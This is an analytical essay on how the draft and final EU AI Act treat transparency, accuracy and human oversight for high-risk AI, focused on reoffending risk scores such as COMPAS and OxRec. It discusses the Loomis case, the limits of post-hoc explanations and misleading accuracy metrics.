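# Transparency, accuracy and human oversight in the draft EU AI Act: what the terms require in criminal justice and other high-stakes fields

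## How the 2021 proposal regulates high-risk AI, and where criminal justice fits

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Like EU rules for lifts, toys and medical devices, it lets a company sell a risky system anywhere in the Union once the company has shown that the system meets a common list of requirements. The European Commission issued the first draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, on 21 April 2021. Under this proposal, a court or prison may use software that scores people's risk of reoffending if the software is transparent, accurate and open to human oversight. Lawyers and researchers have argued ever since about what those conditions require.

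The proposal took three years to become law. The European Parliament voted for a revised text on 13 March 2024, and the Council approved it on 21 May. The final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems used by police and courts were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline kept current by Parliament's research service, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. So a company that sells a risk score to a court does not yet have to meet the high-risk rules. The 2021 wording still matters because the final Act keeps its key terms. Systems must be "sufficiently transparent", reach an "appropriate level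 of accuracy" and allow people to oversee them effectively.

### Banned uses, conditional uses and the rest

The Commission sorted AI by its use, with the stated aim of fitting the rules to "the intensity and scope of the risks that AI systems can generate". *Legal AI Systems in the EU's proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini, 2021) identifies four levels of risk in the proposal: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

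Article 5 bans the unacceptable uses. It prohibits using AI to manipulate people harmfully, whether through subliminal techniques or by exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people. Public authorities may not use social scoring, which means rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personality and then treating them worse in unrelated settings or disproportionately. Police may not use live facial recognition or other live biometric identification in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing child. Like social scores, reoffending scores rate people on past conduct and personal traits and can lead to harsher treatment by the state, but the Commission permitted them by listing them as a high-risk use. Legislators later tightened the rules slightly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the final Act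 bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality assessment, with an exception for systems that support a human assessment.

Under the proposal's lightest rules, people must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. The proposal imposes no duties on most other AI, which is covered only by voluntary codes of conduct.

High-risk systems fall between the banned uses and those subject only to these light duties. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, border control, policing and the courts. The Commission may add uses within those areas by itself, but as Schwemer and colleagues point out, adding a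 ninth area requires new legislation. Being listed does not make a use lawful, because under Recital 41 other EU or national law may still forbid a system that meets every requirement in the Act.

The European Commission's memorandum accompanying the text described the high-risk requirements as "strictly necessary to mitigate the risks to fundamental rights and safety". Mitigating risks means reducing them, and the requirements are designed on the assumption that some risk will remain even after a provider has fully complied.

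### The requirements and who must meet them

Articles 9 to 15 contain the conditions.

| Article | Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | The provider identifies and reduces risks throughout the system's life, until those that remain are acceptable. |
| 10 | Data | The provider trains and tests the system on data that are relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. |
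| 11 | Technical documentation | Before the system goes on sale, the provider writes a file that lets authorities check compliance. |
| 12 | Record-keeping | The system logs events automatically while it runs. |
| 13 | Transparency | Those who use the system can interpret its output and have clear instructions for doing so. |
| 14 | Human oversight | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. |
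| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system reaches an appropriate level of each for its purpose, and the instructions state its accuracy. |

Nearly all of this work falls to the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A public body that builds its own tool can also be a provider. Before the sale, the provider must check that the system meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For police and court tools, the provider carries out this check itself, on its own responsibility. Among the uses in Annex III, the Commission reserved outside assessment for remote biometric identification. It reasoned that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with AI of this kind, and that outside checks should stay limited at least at first.

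The deployer, which the proposal calls the "user", is the body that uses the system, such as a court, a police force or a parole board. Under Article 29, it must follow the provider's instructions, ensure that any input data it controls is relevant, monitor the system's performance, keep the logs it holds, and suspend use and alert the provider if a serious risk appears. The proposal lets deployers organise human oversight as they see fit, within the measures the provider has indicated. The final Act is stricter about oversight. *Judges-in-the-loop?*, a legal article on courts under the Act, explains that an institution deploying a high-risk system must ensure that the people who oversee it have the competence, training, authority and support to do so.

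In criminal justice, the affected person is the defendant or prisoner whom the score describes. Under Recital 42, the requirements should shield "affected persons" from risk, but Article 3 does not define the term. Schwemer and colleagues observe that the proposal creates no new rights for individuals. The instructions that explain a score go to the court or the prison, and the technical file is for the authorities. A defendant who believes that a score is wrong must therefore seek a remedy in criminal procedure or data protection law, or rely on a regulator to act. This arrangement is ordinary in product law, but it is harder to accept when the affected person is on trial.

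### Human oversight as the last safeguard

Most of the requirements apply mainly to a system's data, design, documentation and testing, before a judge or probation officer sees a score. Article 9 then allows a provider to release a system that still carries some risk, provided that this residual risk "is judged acceptable" and the provider tells the deployer about it. The article does not specify who makes that judgment, but it will usually be the provider, because self-assessment is the rule for police and court tools.

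Article 14(2) aims human oversight at risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that "persist notwithstanding the application of other requirements". Suppose a provider has trained a tool on representative data, documented it fully and stated its accuracy honestly. The tool rates one man as likely to reoffend, largely because of an old conviction that an appeal court has since quashed. The provider could not have caught this error in the design phase because it concerns one file. Article 14 is meant to enable a judge who knows of the appeal to disregard the score.

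Oversight is thus a mitigating requirement, since it makes acceptable a system that would be too dangerous if its output took effect automatically. But the less the other articles require, the more errors reach the judge, so a lenient reading of "appropriate" accuracy makes the overseer's task harder. If the overseer tends to accept wrong scores, the errors affect the person concerned with an official's approval.

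### Which police and court tools count as high-risk

Point 6 of Annex III covers law enforcement. Point 6(a) includes AI systems that law enforcement authorities use for individual assessments of "the risk of a natural person for offending or reoffending". Point 6(e) adds systems that predict crimes from a person's profile, or that assess personality traits or past criminal behaviour, and 6(f) adds profiling during an investigation. The other entries cover lie detectors, deepfake detection, tools that rate the reliability of evidence, and software that searches large data sets for crime patterns.

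In the proposal, "law enforcement" means more than the police. The definition in Article 3 includes any public authority competent for "the execution of criminal penalties", so it covers prisons and probation services. *Probation services in light of the European Artificial Intelligence AI Act* (2024), a Dutch working paper published by the Confederation of European Probation (CEP), therefore gives the quantitative assessment of reoffending risk as an example of a high-risk system. The final Act keeps the high-risk entry for these assessments but narrows it. According to the recital on police tools, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, they remain high-risk if they fall outside the Act's ban and do not rest solely on profiling. In its service desk's guidance on the final Act, the European Commission treats a score for an individual as high-risk but excludes software that predicts where crime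 will occur from the same entry.

Courts are harder to place because the definition of a law enforcement authority mentions preventing, investigating, detecting and prosecuting crime and carrying out sentences, but not trying cases. A tool made for judges must therefore qualify as high-risk under point 8, on the administration of justice. Its only entry covers systems meant to "assist a judicial authority" in researching and interpreting the facts and the law and applying the law to a case. The reason, according to Recital 40, is the danger that bias, error and opacity pose to a fair trial. The recital also excludes purely ancillary work that does not affect individual cases, such as anonymising judgments, routine administration or allocating resources. Poland's system for randomly assigning cases to judges, in use in 364 courts when Schwemer and colleagues wrote, would probably be excluded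 on that ground, although it is debatable whether the choice of judge affects a case.

Point 8 does not make clear whether it covers reoffending scores. Schwemer and colleagues read the entry literally and conclude that its parts are cumulative, so a system would qualify only if it helps with facts, with law, and with applying the law to the facts. A reoffending score does not research the law, so it would fall outside point 8 on this reading. The entry can also be read to include the score, because a person's risk of reoffending is a fact that the judge must establish and weigh before applying the law on bail or sentence, and software that supplies it helps the judge do so. This second reading fits Recital 40 better, since a wrong or opaque score threatens a fair trial whether or not the software also researches the law. The text also leaves "judicial authority" and "assist" undefined.

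The question will not arise for many tools, because their makers sell them to prisons or probation services, where point 6 covers them. It matters for a product marketed to judges alone. The answer depends on the tool's intended purpose, which under Article 3 is the purpose the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical file. A deployer can change that purpose by using the tool differently. If a court sets sentences with a high-risk tool sold for planning treatment in prison, Article 28 makes the court the provider, with all of a provider's obligations.

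### COMPAS and OxRec

Two risk assessment tools illustrate the problems the requirements would have to address. The first, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), is an American tool owned by Equivant, formerly Northpointe. Some US courts consult its scores when making decisions about defendants. The software collects 137 inputs about a person, but because it is proprietary, neither the defendant nor the judge can see how it combines them into a score or which ones carry much weight. Under Article 2, which covers providers outside the EU, the proposal would apply to COMPAS if Equivant put it on the EU market or if a court in the EU used its output.

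OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, is a published statistical model that estimates the chance that a released prisoner will commit a violent offence. It uses facts such as income, marital status, alcohol and drug use, and mental illness, and anyone can look up how much each fact adds to the estimate. Seena Fazel and colleagues developed it from data on convicted people in Sweden and later tested it on data from the Netherlands. Each country has its own online version.

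Software that applies a formula of this kind counts as AI under the proposal, because Annex I lists "statistical approaches" alongside machine learning. The final Act replaced that list with a general definition based on a system's ability to infer its outputs from its inputs, which leaves more room for argument about whether simple models qualify. CEP, writing in 2024, still treats risk assessments built on statistical methods as high-risk.

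Europe has its own tools in daily use. Catalonia has run one, RisCanvi, since 2009. The University of Groningen's *AI adrift between regulation and implementation of AI in criminal procedure* reports that RisCanvi's scores are meant for expert teams trained to interpret them, but also reach judges and prosecutors who lack that training.

### Ambiguous terms and vague terms

Critics of the proposal argue that its safeguards cannot protect a defendant until someone specifies what they mean for a particular use, and that the text does not do so. They object to both ambiguity and vagueness. A term is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings and the text does not specify which applies. For example, "accuracy" could mean that most of a reoffending tool's predictions come true, or that the tool seldom flags a person who would not have reoffended, and the same tool can do well by one measure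 and badly by the other. A term is vague when it has one meaning but no clear threshold for satisfying it. Even if everyone agreed to measure accuracy as the share of predictions that come true, Article 15 would require only an "appropriate level", without specifying whether 70 per cent is appropriate for a decision about jail. Until someone specifies the meaning and the threshold, the makers of two very different tools can both declare that they comply, and a defendant has little basis for challenging either.

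The European Commission kept the terms general on purpose. It called them "principle-based requirements", wanted a framework that would outlast particular technologies, and expected harmonised standards, written by European standards bodies, to supply the detail. Article 15 applies to a prison's scoring tool, a filter for job applications and the controls of a water network, and no single accuracy figure would suit all of them. This is a reasonable defence of vague terms, because standards bodies can later set a different threshold for each field. It is a weaker defence of ambiguous ones, because a provider that must choose between several meanings of accuracy has a strong incentive to choose the one that makes its own product look best.

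## Transparency: what must be disclosed, and to whom

In the proposal, "transparency" is both vague and ambiguous. It can mean telling a defendant that software has scored him, giving the court a manual, or publishing the formula so that anyone can check it. A provider can do any of these without doing the others. Article 13, the main transparency rule for high-risk systems, covers informing the court or prison that uses a system, not the defendant.

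### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 first requires providers to design the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for users, meaning deployers, to "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately".

A system therefore passes if the deployer can use the output, but "interpret" covers several levels of understanding, and Article 13 does not specify which is enough. Suppose a report rates a man 8 out of 10 for risk of reoffending. A judge might know only that 8 counts as high. She might also know what share of people with that score went on to reoffend, or know as well which facts about the man produced the 8 and how much each one counted.

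Its next sentence requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" to help providers and deployers meet their other obligations. A deployer's other obligations are mainly in Article 29, and none of them involves explaining a score to the person it describes. A provider can therefore argue that a tool is transparent enough if a court can follow the manual.

Recital 47 justifies the rule on the ground that some systems are "incomprehensible to or too complex for natural persons". That is a fair description of a neural network with millions of parameters. It fits COMPAS less well, because its method is kept secret for commercial reasons and may be quite simple.

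The rest of Article 13 deals with the instructions for use, which must be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to users. They must cover:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it showed in testing, and any circumstances that could change them;
- foreseeable uses and misuses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
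- its performance on the people or groups on whom deployers will use it;
- where appropriate, the input data it needs and information about the data used to train and test it;
- any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance;
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting the output;
- its expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs.

This list would be a real improvement on a bare score, because it would tell a judge whether the makers designed the tool for sentencing, how well it did in tests and whether it did worse for some groups. But a provider can complete every item without revealing the formula the software uses to turn a criminal record into a score.

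Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, conclude that Article 13 arguably creates no duty to explain, at least as computer scientists use the word. They read it as requiring some transparency about how the system functions, but note that the draft leaves the technical meaning of interpretability open. That meaning determines whether providers can sell "black-box" models, whose workings people cannot follow, for any high-risk use. They cannot if deployers must be able to trace every step from input to output, but they can if a general description in a good manual is enough.

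### Article 52: telling people that they face an AI

Transparency has a much simpler meaning in Article 52. Besides the duties on chatbots and deepfakes, the article requires deployers to tell people when a system is used to detect their emotions or sort them by biometric traits. The purpose is to prevent deception, and a short notice is enough, without an explanation of how the system works. These duties are now in Article 50 of the final Act and, according to the European Commission, have applied since 2 August 2026.

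A reoffending score would normally fall outside Article 52 because the defendant does not interact with the software, which may do no more than process his file. Article 52's chatbot rule also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, unless the public can use them to report an offence. A court and its supplier could therefore comply fully with Articles 13 and 52 without anyone telling the defendant that a score existed. The proposal does create a public database of high-risk systems, but it would show him only that a tool was on the market, not whether his file contained a score.

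Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022), in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, compared the proposal with three earlier EU policy documents on AI. All four cover much the same ideas: explainability, interpretability, communication, auditability, traceability, information provision, record-keeping and documentation. They found that the proposal is the least consistent in relating these ideas to one another. It uses "transparency" to mean interpretability in Article 13 and communication in Article 52, and it treats documentation and record-keeping as largely separate matters. The researchers also examined ten EU laws in other fields, from financial markets to working conditions, and found that all ten require transparency without defining it.

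Their complaint about separate treatment is less serious, since a provider must keep logs whether or not this counts as transparency under the law. The double meaning does more harm because it lets a company truthfully call its product transparent when it is transparent in only one of these senses.

### Six meanings and three recipients

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) argue in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* that computer scientists tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm and an end in itself, while in law it is a means to other ends, such as holding someone accountable. A useful definition therefore depends on what the recipient needs to do. A judge has to decide how much weight to give a reoffending score, a defendant may want to contest it, and a regulator must check whether the product is lawful. The table applies six meanings of transparency to such a score.

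| Meaning | What a judge receives | What a defendant receives | What a regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of use | Notice that software produced the rating | Notice that a score exists, so that he can ask about it | A record of which courts and prisons use the tool |
| Documentation | Instructions with the tool's purpose, tested accuracy and known limits | The same instructions, if someone shares them | The full technical file |
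| Interpretable model | A formula that shows how each fact raises or lowers the score | The means to recalculate his own score | A complete rule to inspect for unlawful factors |
| Explanation of one decision | The facts that counted most in this case | Specific reasons that he can dispute | Single examples, which reveal little about the system as a whole |
| Traceability | A record of the data entered and the version of the software | The chance to find a wrong entry in his file | The means to reconstruct events after a complaint |
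| Access for auditors | An independent report on how well the tool works | The same report, or tests by his own expert | Data and code that its staff can test directly |

The proposal gives regulators the most information. Under Article 64, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the rules, get full access to the data that a provider used to train and test a system. They can also obtain the source code if they give reasons and need it to assess compliance. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents and, if those are not enough, ask for technical tests. If a police force or prison service builds its own tool, the technical file stays on its premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may see it. The judge gets only the instructions for use, and the defendant gets none of this material.

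This arrangement has a practical justification, because a regulator can employ people who read code, whereas few defendants could do much with it. But a regulator assesses a product in general, perhaps years before or after a particular trial, and does not argue at a sentencing hearing that the tool has misjudged a particular defendant.

### What Eric Loomis asked to see

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case about COMPAS, shows what a defendant can and cannot do with partial disclosure. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge ordered a background report, which included a COMPAS assessment. Three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, showed a high risk of reoffending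 before trial, in general and violently.

The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed consecutive sentences that began with six years in confinement.

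Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. American defendants have a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he argued that he could not verify the scores without knowing how COMPAS weighed the facts about him. Northpointe, as Equivant was then called, treated that weighting as a trade secret. Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know whether the software had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

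The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis. He and the judge had seen the same copy of the assessment, which listed 21 questions with their answers, including 12 previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could correct any wrong answer and use other evidence to argue that the scores were mistaken. This distinguished his case from earlier ones in which judges had relied on reports that defendants could not see.

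This reasoning works for clerical errors. A defendant can check a record of 12 arrests and object if the true number is two. But he still does not know whether the twelfth arrest counted as much as the first, or whether his age mattered more than all of them together. If he points to a steady job as evidence that the score is too high, neither he nor the judge can tell whether the software has already taken the job into account. The court let Loomis see COMPAS's inputs and output, but he had asked how the software got from one to the other.

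The secrecy also hampered the court. Loomis argued that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court did not settle which was right, but accepted the use of gender, reasoning that it makes the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe about the tool.

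Instead of ordering disclosure, the court required warnings. Any background report that includes a COMPAS assessment must now tell the judge that:

- the company has withheld how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high-risk;
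- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- its makers developed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community, and they must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

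The Wisconsin warnings are close to the instructions that Article 13 would require. Under Article 13, Northpointe would have had to state the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy and its performance on the relevant groups. The judge would have known much of this before sentencing Loomis, though Loomis would still not have known how the tool weighted its inputs.

Loomis already had disclosure of use, and the list of questions and answers gave him much of the traceability. An interpretable model would have given him what he asked for and settled the dispute about gender. An explanation of his own score would probably have been less useful, because it might well have cited his arrests, and the opinion mentions no claim by him that the list of arrests was wrong. An independent audit could have established whether COMPAS works for people in Wisconsin, and the auditor would have needed only scores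 and later criminal records, not the formula. The news organisation ProPublica had just published a similar analysis, using data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida.

More disclosure might not have shortened his sentence. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the higher court gave weight to that statement. But when a judge does rely on the score, the missing step could decide the defendant's case.

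### Why explanations after the fact can fail

If a company will not publish its formula, explaining each score seems like a sensible compromise. Computer scientists have developed programs that produce "post-hoc" explanations, meaning explanations generated after the main system has given its output. Some, such as LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each fact contributed to the result. Others produce counterfactuals, which describe a change that would have led to a different result, such as "he would have been rated medium risk if he had had a job". Much of the appeal of both types is that the company does not have to disclose its model.

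Bordt and colleagues argue that such explanations can work when everyone wants the same thing. A company that makes software for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want correct diagnoses, so the company has reason to provide the most helpful explanation it can. But a bank that has refused someone a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has an incentive to offer one that is hard to dispute. The paper lists bail and sentencing among the decisions where this conflict arises.

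The provider does not need to lie. Imagine a secret tool that adds one point for each previous arrest, two points for being unemployed and two for being under 25, and rates anyone with eight points or more as high-risk. A 22-year-old man with no job and five arrests has nine points. All of these statements about him are true:

- With two fewer arrests, he would not have been high-risk.
- With a job, he would not have been high-risk.
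- At the age of 25, he would not have been high-risk.

The company can choose which reason to give him. Arrests sound like a fair reason for a high score, while a defence lawyer might well object to the use of his age, so the company has an incentive to mention the arrests. The man cannot find out what it left out because he does not have the formula.

Estimates of how much each fact contributed have the same weakness, because they depend on the comparison chosen. Compared with a 30-year-old who has a job and no arrests, the man has nine extra points, five of them from his arrests. Compared with a 30-year-old who has a job and five arrests, he has four extra points, none of them from his arrests. Both calculations are correct. Real tools may use dozens of facts that affect one another, which gives the provider far more choice. Gyevnar and colleagues note that different explanation methods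 can produce very different results from the same data.

Bordt and colleagues think that checking the explanations does not help much. An examiner can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with enough access to do more would usually learn more by testing the decisions themselves.

Their argument applies better to a bank than to a court. They assume that a system's developer and the body using it typically have the same interests, but a judge is supposed to be neutral between the state and the defendant, and may want to know what is wrong with a score. Even so, the explanation comes from the software of a supplier that wants to keep its customers, and a judge who lacks the formula is no better able than the defendant to notice what the explanation leaves out.

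### Simple published models and trade secrets

One answer is to use models that need no separate explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the only way to leave the deployer of a black box no discretion is to forbid black boxes and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained models. OxRec, the published tool for estimating violent reoffending, is one such model in criminal justice. If the imaginary tool above were public, the man could work out all three statements for himself, and the company could no longer choose between them.

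Gyevnar and colleagues accept the common objection that simple, interpretable models are usually less accurate, but the loss of accuracy may be small when predicting reoffending. In her opinion in Loomis, Justice Abrahamson of the Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model that used only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests performed as well as COMPAS. One study cannot settle the matter, but it does put the burden on sellers of secret tools to show what benefit the secrecy brings.

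As Gyevnar and colleagues point out, a list of weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson, so a defendant may need a lawyer or an expert to make use of a published model. Publishing the formula also does not reveal why its makers set the threshold for "high risk" where they did, which is partly a choice about values.

Companies object that a firm that has spent years developing a tool may lose its advantage if rivals can copy the formula, and that some firms might stop making such tools. Article 70 of the proposal obliges authorities to protect trade secrets and source code that they obtain in their work. Commercial secrecy is a good reason for a regulator not to post a company's code online, but a much weaker reason for withholding the weights from someone whom the state wants to imprison, because a public body can choose a published tool instead. Article 70 also leaves in place any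 duty to provide information under national criminal law, so the proposal would not stop a member state from requiring disclosure to the defence.

### What the final Act added for affected persons

The final Act, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, replaces "users" with "deployers", which makes clear that the article is not about defendants. Legislators put the new rights for affected persons in other articles.

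One of them is a right to notice. Under paragraph 11 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III must inform people when such a system is used to make, or help make, decisions about them. This fills the gap that Article 52 left, since it covers a score that a person never sees.

For law enforcement, however, the same paragraph refers to Article 13 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Law enforcement here includes prisons and probation services, so what a prisoner learns about a risk score will depend on that older article and on how his country has put it into national law. Courts do not clearly count as law enforcement, so a defendant whose judge uses a scoring tool directly may have a firmer right to notice than a prisoner scored by the probation service with similar software.

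The other addition is a right to an explanation. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, points out that the Commission had left this right out of its proposal. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, covers decisions a deployer bases on output from an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, covering the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

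Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Scholars had long argued over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains one. Gyevnar and colleagues describe how some derived it from several articles, including one on decisions "based solely on automated processing", while others doubted that it existed or would be of much use. Article 86 is more explicit, and it does not require the decision to be fully automated, which matters in court because a judge normally makes the final decision.

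Unlike the rule on notice, Article 86 contains no special clause for law enforcement. But it is subject to exceptions and restrictions in EU law, or in national law that complies with EU law, so a member state may be able to limit the right in criminal cases. In a recital in *AI Act Documents*, the legislators acknowledge that suspects have difficulty getting meaningful information about these systems, which makes it harder to challenge the results in court.

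The wording of Article 86 creates a further problem for defendants because it refers to a decision "taken by the deployer", and in criminal justice one body often runs the software while another decides. In Loomis's case, Wisconsin's corrections department had adopted COMPAS, but a judge passed the sentence. If a European probation service produces a score and a judge reads it in a report, it is unclear whether the court is a deployer. If it is not, the court has no duty under Article 86 to explain its decision, and the duty falls on a probation service that did not make it.

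The explanation required by Article 86 is also limited in content. It must cover the system's role and the decision, which is different from explaining how the system reached its output. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 must give people enough insight to challenge AI decisions effectively, but the text does not set that standard. A deployer cannot pass on weights that the provider has never disclosed to it, and Article 13 does not clearly oblige the provider to disclose them. The judge in Loomis's case could arguably have satisfied Article 86 by repeating his statement at the later hearing that the crime was serious, Loomis had a poor record under supervision, and the COMPAS score supported the same conclusion.

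## Accuracy: why one number cannot say whether a risk score is good enough

A defendant who knew exactly how a tool had produced his score would still not know how often such scores are wrong. Article 15 of the proposal addresses this by requiring an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the European Commission did not specify which measure of accuracy to use, how good the result must be, or what the tool must outperform.

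In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of predictions that come true. The Commission's request to the European standards bodies deliberately defines it more broadly, as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed", according to CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a think tank report. That definition suits a law with such a wide scope, but CERRE warns that it makes the term harder to apply consistently, because performance could then include speed or completeness. Under this definition, a risk score's accuracy depends largely on its task. A tool can be good at ranking prisoners for scarce places on a treatment programme but poor at deciding whom to jail.

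*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices behind any claim about accuracy: which measures to use, how to combine them, what data to test on, and what result is good enough. Each involves a judgement about which errors matter most. The paper's opening example is an app for detecting skin cancer with a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent. Melanoma is so rare that a program could get a similar figure by classifying everyone as healthy. Accuracy figures for predictions of reoffending can mislead in the same way wherever most people do not reoffend.

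Article 9 limits the provider's freedom a little. The provider still chooses its measures and thresholds, but it must define them before it tests the system, so it may not try a dozen measures and report the most flattering one.

### The same scores at two thresholds

In *Code is law*, Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024) worked out what would happen if judges simply followed COMPAS. They used ProPublica's records from Broward County, Florida, which show each defendant's COMPAS result and any new charge over two years. They randomly set aside 1,440 of the 5,759 defendants as a test set. Of these, 514 reoffended, meaning they faced a new charge, and 926 did not.

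COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, so a court that wants to act on them needs a threshold. If a judge jails everyone who scores 4 or more and releases the rest, she jails 577 people who would not have reoffended (false positives) and releases 73 who do reoffend (false negatives). If she raises the threshold to 7, the false positives fall to 239 and the false negatives rise to 275.

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, which is 577 out of 926 at a threshold of 4. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who are missed, here 73 out of 514. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions across both groups. At the same threshold, the judge is right about 441 reoffenders and 349 others, so accuracy is 790 out of 1,440.

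| Rule | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail at a score of 4 or more | 577 | 73 | 54.9% | 62.3% | 14.2% |
| Jail at a score of 7 or more | 239 | 275 | 64.3% | 25.8% | 53.5% |
| Release everyone | 0 | 514 | 64.3% | 0% | 100% |

A threshold of 7 is much more accurate than a threshold of 4. But a judge who ignored COMPAS and released everyone would make 514 errors, the same number as a judge who jailed people at the threshold of 7. The second judge would jail 478 people, half of whom would have reoffended. The two policies are equally accurate because accuracy counts a needless detention and a missed reoffender as one error each.

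Accuracy figures look more impressive when reoffending is rarer. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested COMPAS on violent reoffending in the same county, where 11 per cent of their sample were later arrested for a violent crime. COMPAS was 89 per cent accurate, about the same as predicting that nobody would reoffend. A provider could truthfully print "89 per cent accurate" in the instructions for use, and few judges would guess that they could be as accurate without the software.

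COMPAS does better in another sample from the same county's records. Engel and colleagues combined ProPublica's files with data that other researchers had collected again, and 36 per cent of the people in their test set reoffended. In the sample that Lin and colleagues used for reoffending of any kind, 48 per cent did. Releasing everyone in that sample would be right only 52 per cent of the time, while COMPAS was right 65 per cent of the time. Whether the tool looks useful therefore depends partly on how researchers select people and count their offences.

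Engel and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is biased against defendants in general, because at most thresholds it produces more needless detentions than a rule designed to maximise accuracy. They attribute this to the fairly low risk of reoffending among most people whom police arrest. In simulations with 10,000 defendants, a low threshold flagged many more harmless people when most of the group was low-risk than when risks were spread evenly.

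The charge of bias is too strong. The researchers call a score of 4 medium and 7 high, but COMPAS labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, as *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* also reports. A judge who jailed everyone scoring 4 or higher would be jailing some people the company calls low-risk. Engel and colleagues also rebuilt the ten score bands from COMPAS's raw results, so their thresholds only approximate those on a real report. Their stronger criticism is that the company leaves the choice of threshold to the court without telling the judge how many needless detentions each threshold would cause.

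### Ranking people and estimating their risk

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A tool that ranks people perfectly gets 1.0, and one that assigns scores at random gets about 0.5.

For COMPAS, published AUCs range from about 0.68 to 0.73. OxRec reached 0.76 over two years in Sweden, where its makers developed it, but only 0.67 to 0.69 in the Netherlands. At 0.70, a tool ranks the wrong person higher in three out of ten such pairs, compared with five out of ten for a coin toss. Releasing everyone, which looked good on accuracy, amounts to giving everyone the same score, so its AUC is only 0.5.

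The AUC suits some decisions better than others. If a probation service can closely supervise only half of its clients, it needs to know who belongs in the riskier half, and a good ranking is enough. A judge deciding whether to jail someone also needs to know how large the risk is, which the AUC does not measure. If a provider doubled every estimate, from 10 per cent to 20 and from 40 to 80, the order would stay the same and so would the AUC.

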